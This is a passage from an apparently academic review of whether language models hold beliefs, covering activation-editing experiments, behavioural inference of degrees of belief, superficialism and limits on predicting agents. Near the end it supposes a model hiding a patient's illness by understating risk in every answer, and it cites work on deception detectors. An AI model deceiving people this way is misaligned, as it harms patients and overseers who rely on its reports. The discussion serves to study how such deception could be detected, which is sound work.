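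For the causal test, the researchers took activations from which they could decode the answer the model hadn't chosen. They added these to the model's activations at every tenth token as it continued reasoning, then compared its scores for the two answers just before it answered. Between 66.7 and 85.4 per cent of these edits succeeded, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the change.

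An edit counted as successful if it moved the difference between the two scores in the intended direction. If Paris led London by 6.0 before the edit and 5.9 afterwards, the edit would count as a success even though the model would still answer "Paris". The researchers compared their success rate with the 50 per cent that random changes would give. Comparing it with the effect of random vectors of the same size, as Okcu and colleagues did, would be a stricter test because it would show whether the content of the added activations mattered.

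They also tested whether the models could monitor these states. After 30 labelled examples, with no explanation of the labels, the models had to classify the dominance of an answer as low, medium or high. On factual questions they were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Adding activations for the false answer to Gemma's run raised the share of "high" ratings for that answer from 17 to 47 per cent, so Gemma was probably not just classifying the wording of the questions. This monitoring is a weak form of the access that Stich expects of beliefs, but a model can detect that a concept is prominent without being able to tell whether it believes anything about it.

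### Why one set of edits worked better

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they define success differently. Okcu and colleagues required the model to choose one specific move out of four. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues required only a shift in the right direction between two answers, so many of their successes might have counted as failures in the grid-world study.

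The timing of the edits could matter even more. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues edited the model while it was still writing, so an early edit could change the next sentence, which the model would then read when it answered. Okcu and colleagues edited the end of a finished piece of reasoning and forced an immediate answer. Their own experiments showed that the written reasoning strongly influences the choice. A fairer comparison would apply the edits to the grid agent at the start of its reasoning and let it continue, or keep Llama's reasoning fixed and edit only the last few tokens.

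The edited states also differ in how directly they affect the action. In the factual task, the representation of New York is already nearly the answer, so strengthening it could make the model more likely to write "New York" without changing what it takes to be true about France. A belief that the agent is at row 3, column 4 doesn't favour any move until the agent combines it with the positions of the walls and the goal. Changing the agent's moves by editing that belief would be harder, but it would be much better evidence that the agent uses the belief.

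### The same edit with a different goal

No one seems to have edited a language model's belief and then repeated the edit after changing the model's goal. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues could have done something similar, since they told the model to trust the user in some prompts and its own knowledge in others. They left these prompts out of the causal test because the instructions might have interfered with the edits unpredictably.

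*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's well-known definition of belief, on which believing that P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, "whatever they are", if P and one's other beliefs were true. The missing test is therefore whether an edit's effect adapts when the agent's goal changes, which testing under a single goal can't show.

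Several studies have done part of what the test requires. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) moved a goal from one setting to another. They recorded part of a model's activations as it was about to write code for a particular step, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they inserted these activations into the model as it wrote a program in another programming language, it usually wrote code for the same step in that language. The inserted state therefore adapted to a new situation, as a goal should, but the researchers didn't edit what the model took to be true.

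*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes separate edits to belief and desire in a network that observes other agents and predicts where they are going. One channel represents which places an agent believes are open, and another represents what it wants. Marking the agent's likely destination as closed in the belief channel, while leaving the desire channel unchanged, made the network less likely to predict that destination. The effect was clear for agents new to the network and borderline for familiar ones. But the designers built the two channels into the network, and the beliefs are ones it attributes to other agents.

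*EVOKE* (2026) instead trains a language-model agent on the same situations with different goals. At an online checkout, for example, the agent should place the order if its goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if its goal is to revise the selection. This training encourages the agent to represent what each action does separately from its goal, which makes it a promising subject for the test.

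This may be easiest to try with the file agents. A researcher could cut off an agent's reasoning right after the statement that a file is unlocked, before any mention of what to do, and change "unlocked" to "locked". Under the original instructions, the agent should then leave the file alone. If the researcher repeats the edit with instructions to archive only locked files, the agent should move it. If the agent leaves the file alone both times, the edit probably discouraged the action without changing what the agent took to be true. The researcher could then look for a change in the activations that has the same two effects without editing the text.

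## Beliefs inferred from behaviour alone

Every experiment so far has required finding a state inside a network before editing it. Interpretationists don't think belief depends on finding such a state. On their view, a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is rational, so a researcher could find out what a language model believes by asking it enough questions. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside language models because they considered the models' behaviour too limited for this. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder systematically test the behavioural approach.

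### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief in an uncertain claim, could predict the model's responses to many prompts about that claim. They tested claims that a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age and weight; that a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players try to expose hidden enemies through discussion; and that one condition of a social-science experiment produced a higher average result than the other.

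Each subject had 500 cases, with 16 prompts for each case. Three prompts asked how likely the claim was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions varied the stakes in three equivalent ways. For example, one prompt told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least one third. Another stated that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The last offered a bet that would win two points if the patient was sick and lose one if not. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three once the probability of disease reaches one third.

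The number is called z, and the formula for a yes-or-no decision is:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z)

Here a = 1 means yes, and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the inverse of the sigmoid function. Each prompt has its own α and positive β, which apply to every case, and each case has its own z, which is the same under every prompt. Suppose a prompt tells the model to screen at a probability of 20 per cent or more, and fitting gives α = 2.77 and β = 2. The formula then predicts a yes 94 per cent of the time for a patient with z = 0.5, 50 per cent for z = 0.2, and 16 per cent for z = 0.1.

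After fitting the formula on some of the cases, the researchers inferred z for each new case from the model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. One score was the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing. They tested nine models, from the small open model Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. The weaker models were much less predictable.

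A harder test used a version of the formula that takes the threshold from the prompt:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ))

τ is the probability at which the prompt's instructions call for a yes, and α and β are now the same for all these prompts. This let the researchers fit the formula without any bets, or without any Werewolf cases, and then predict the responses they had left out. For the best models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models they were considerably worse than before. The strong models therefore pass a behavioural version of the uniformity standard, whether or not they use one internal code for all three subjects.

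Weaker models also tended to require a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this, so it needn't be irrational. They suggest that these models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. In the best models, the effect largely disappeared, and the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

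### Why the formula has to be simple

If the researchers had allowed any link between z and the responses, one number would always have been enough to fit them. Suppose a model answers four prompts about a patient with yes, no, yes and yes. Let z be 0.1011, and predict yes for each prompt if the corresponding digit after the decimal point is 1, and no if it is 0. This fits perfectly, but a z chosen this way would fit just as well if the model had answered by coin toss, so z gives no information about what the model believes about the patient's kidneys.

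Predicting new answers exposes that trick, because the digits for unseen answers are unknown, but it doesn't expose every bad link. If a model bet on kidney disease only when it rated the disease either very likely or very unlikely, its bets would be perfectly predictable from z, but they wouldn't make sense as the result of that degree of belief. Requiring β to be positive excludes this case, since a yes must then become more likely as z rises. Wilder makes the general point in his essay that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* fits a behavioural model to a language model's earlier choices between profiles with different attributes. The behavioural model also predicts new choices well, but it explains them by which attributes matter most, which is closer to a preference than a belief.

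The simple formula doesn't seem to leave much out. Smolin and Wilder tried replacing its straight line with a more flexible rising curve, and giving each case two numbers instead of one, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions. They also checked whether the models' decisions contained information about the true answer beyond what z contained. If a model's decisions drew on information about a patient that z didn't reflect, they should sometimes be better than z would predict. The decisions of the most capable models contained little of this extra information.

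The prompts vary the stakes, so z has to combine with different instructions to produce different decisions, which is part of what the use standard requires. But every bet pays out if the claim is true, so a readiness to say yes about some patients would look rather like a belief that they are sick. The stated probabilities predict the decisions, which counts against this explanation, but a bet that pays out if the patient is healthy would test it directly. A model with a high z should decline that bet.

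The formula also assumes that a model's values don't change from case to case. If a model gave more weight to avoiding missed diagnoses in older patients, z would partly reflect that weight. Anyone separating beliefs from goals has to make extra assumptions like this one, which is at least reasonable here.

### Belief as a pattern at the surface

For an interpretationist, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that highly capable models have beliefs about the matters tested, although Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* names Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as interpretationists.

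In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel describes superficialism as the view that what a system believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as what it does and would do, and not on its brain states or the details of its architecture. On a purely behavioural version of this view, a block of balsa wood that somehow always acted like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous would also find them hideous. Schwitzgebel's own version also counts conscious experience and dispositions to draw inferences and form intentions as surface facts.

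His main argument is practical. Suppose two of your friends act, feel and reason in every way as if plaid dungarees were hideous, but one has a very different internal architecture. We could say that only one of them "believes" it and invent another word for the other. But we would then need a third word for what they have in common, and we would use that word in practice, such as when choosing their birthday presents.

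Because nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, Schwitzgebel proposes the term belief* for belief without any commitment to consciousness. A language model has a belief* that P if it consistently affirms P when asked, relies on P where it is relevant, rarely contradicts it, and draws obvious conclusions from P together with its other beliefs*. These dispositions should be fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first said iron, then concluded in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. He denied that the models of that time had beliefs* about such things, but thought they came close enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

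The later results on kidney disease and Werewolf cover consistency and relevance better than stability. In a separate experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. The models had received no new evidence, so by Schwitzgebel's last condition these are rather unstable beliefs*. Treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs would avoid this conclusion. People also change their minds by thinking, and we don't usually conclude that they had no belief beforehand.

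### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede make a weaker claim than the superficialists, because they call for starting from behaviour but largely set aside whether models have beliefs.

They draw on a similar argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Krakauer and colleagues also describe researchers who studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realised that such signals mostly come from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

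For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. They describe a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics and also observed their behaviour, such as whether they chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models debated an issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think this is useful to know even if the models have no real beliefs.

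Friedman and Duede also ask for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. This requirement applies equally to work on internal states. The flexible alignment maps scored 100 per cent even on networks with random weights, so they did not severely test anything the networks had learned. The argument supports studying behaviour first but not exclusively, since the work on electric fish ended with the discovery of an internal mechanism. Friedman and Duede accept that what a model does in one setting may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as suitably cautious.

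### The same answers from different insides

Representationalists object that systems with different internal workings can behave the same way. The extreme case is the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes as a table that stores a response to every input. Suppose the table contained all of GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to the prompts about kidney disease. The answers would still fit the formula, so z would predict them as well as before. But the table doesn't weigh up a patient's age and blood pressure, and it has no state that stands for the probability of disease. If the table has no beliefs, fitting the formula can't be sufficient for belief.

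A lookup table covering every possible conversation, like Blockhead's, couldn't exist. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system with such a wide range of behaviour has to work out its answers. Blockhead therefore can't explain what language models do, but it is still a problem for anyone who says that belief consists in behaviour alone. Schwitzgebel's balsa wood is the same kind of case, and a behavioural superficialist accepts that such systems would have beliefs.

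Schwitzgebel also discusses Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's scientific version of the objection, that a proper theory should define belief by the architecture that produces the behaviour. He replies that this would give us a science of belief in humans or mammals, but aliens or machines might have beliefs on a different basis. This is a good reason not to require human architecture, but it is a weaker reply to a representationalist who requires only that some internal state, made of anything, carry the content and play the right part in reasoning.

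In a more realistic example, Smith and colleagues imagine a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could use this pattern to predict the program's play, even if no component represented discovered attacks and each one emerged from the search. Likewise, a belief could be a real pattern in behaviour even if there is no single state that a researcher could find and edit. Smith and colleagues accept that an explicit representation might be sufficient for belief, but they don't think it is necessary. The chess program's internal states still matter, since changing its record of the board would change its moves.

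### Predicting conduct in a new environment

Internal differences between agents matter in practice if they lead to different behaviour later. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an agent's past behaviour limits what it might do in an environment where it hasn't been observed. They assume that the agent has a world model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed, and that the agent chooses whatever is best according to that model.

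Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Imagine five patients, two with healthy blood pressure. Treatment A cures one of those two and one of the other three, while B cures both of those two and one of the other three. The AI prefers B. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The observations don't show how the other three patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were healthy, so the AI could have learned either of these world models:

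| | Cured by A | Cured by B | Preferred treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, without the drug | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | B |
| With the drug, world model 1 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| With the drug, world model 2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A |

Both models fit all the observations, but an AI with world model 2 would switch to A. The bounds come from the extreme cases for the three uncertain patients. If A would cure all three and B none, A's total is 4 and B's is 2, so B does worse by 0.4 of the patients. If B would cure all three and A none, B's total is 5 and A's is 1, so B does better by 0.8. The AI could therefore believe that B's advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Because this range includes positive and negative values, past behaviour can't rule out either choice.

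The range is narrower if the new situation was common in the old environment. Suppose nine of ten patients had healthy blood pressure, and B cured all nine while A cured none. Even if only A would cure the tenth after that patient takes the drug, B would still cure nine patients and A only one, so we could predict the AI's choice. Observing the AI in several environments helps in the same way. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen, if the AI learns that something has changed and they don't know what change it has in mind.

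Prediction is even harder when the goal is uncertain. If the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the real measure at least 90 per cent of the time when the real measure indicates health, the calculated range for B's advantage widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. Behaviour can never reveal some beliefs, such as an agent's belief that its decisions are unfair, if fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

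These results don't conflict with the successful predictions about new subjects and new kinds of bet. The bounds describe what can be guaranteed from behaviour in the worst case, while the predictions were accurate on average for the cases tested. Those cases also varied the topic and the stakes, but not how the facts in a patient's profile affect one another. If those relationships change, an interpretationist who wants to predict what a medical AI will do has a good reason to look inside it, because the two world models lead to different predictions and the observations don't settle which is correct.

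### Gemini, Qwen and the secret agent

Even in a familiar environment, a language model may seem to change its beliefs whenever the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues compare two cases involving Google's Gemini models. In one, the prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret-service agent guarding documents after a security breach, and the President asked whether the documents were safe. Gemini assured him that they were, and described its own steady voice and rigid posture, as if writing a novel. When Gemini was told after prompts of this kind that it could stop role-playing, and was then asked about itself, it almost always returned to its usual identity.

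In the other case, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to dissuade. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief about which model it was. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

That comparison doesn't quite rule out obedience. A model told to pretend has been told that the claim is false, so it can admit this without disobeying, whereas a model told "you are Qwen" has no such permission. A better test would give Gemini a task that depends on its real identity without asking about it, such as looking up its own technical limits. If Gemini consulted Qwen's documentation, that would be stronger evidence that it believes it is Qwen, though very thorough role-play could produce the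 same behaviour.

Smith and colleagues say the difficulty arises partly because we don't know what language models want. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat or to avoid being eaten, and infer its beliefs from its actions, but we have no such list of drives for a language model. In a conversation there is also little difference between acting and speaking, so we have less chance of seeing the model do something that contradicts what it says.

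This also affects the sixteen prompts. A model that accepts a bet on kidney disease only writes that it would accept, and it has no points to lose. The 13 decisions are therefore evidence about how the model answers questions about decisions. Agents that use tools offer more to observe, and Smolin and Wilder name tasks beyond single decisions as the next step. But if a model's apparent belief changes under role-play, that doesn't show that it had no belief. An actor's lines are poor evidence of what the actor believes, so we look at how the actor behaves after the play.

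### Is an identified representation necessary?

People attribute beliefs to each other without identifying states in the brain, and none of the main theories of belief requires them to. Representationalists require that a suitable state exist and have the right effects, but not that researchers have found it. Dispositionalists and interpretationists don't require a separate state for each belief. Belief therefore doesn't require an identified representation with causal effects, and GPT-5.6 Terra could believe that a patient is sick even if every attempt to edit that belief had failed.

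Examining a model's internal states can still be necessary for knowing what it believes. A model could hide a patient's illness by understating the risk in all sixteen answers, and the formula would return a low z without revealing the deception. An interpretationist could reply that such a model must act on the truth somewhere, or there would be no reason to say it was hiding anything. That may be right, but the model could do so in a situation that nobody has thought to test, and an internal state might reveal the deception sooner.

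Behavioural results can also make intervention tests stricter. Smolin and Wilder suggest using them to specify the behaviour whose mechanism researchers want to find. Suppose a model's answers imply a z of 0.08 for some patient, and a researcher edits a state that supposedly holds this degree of belief to raise it to 0.25. The stated probability should rise to about 0.25. The model should now recommend screening at the thresholds of 10 and 20 per cent, where it previously declined, while still recommending it at 5 per cent and declining at 33 per cent. An edit that only made the model more likely to recommend screening might change the same two decisions, but there would be no reason to expect it to change the stated probability by the matching amount.
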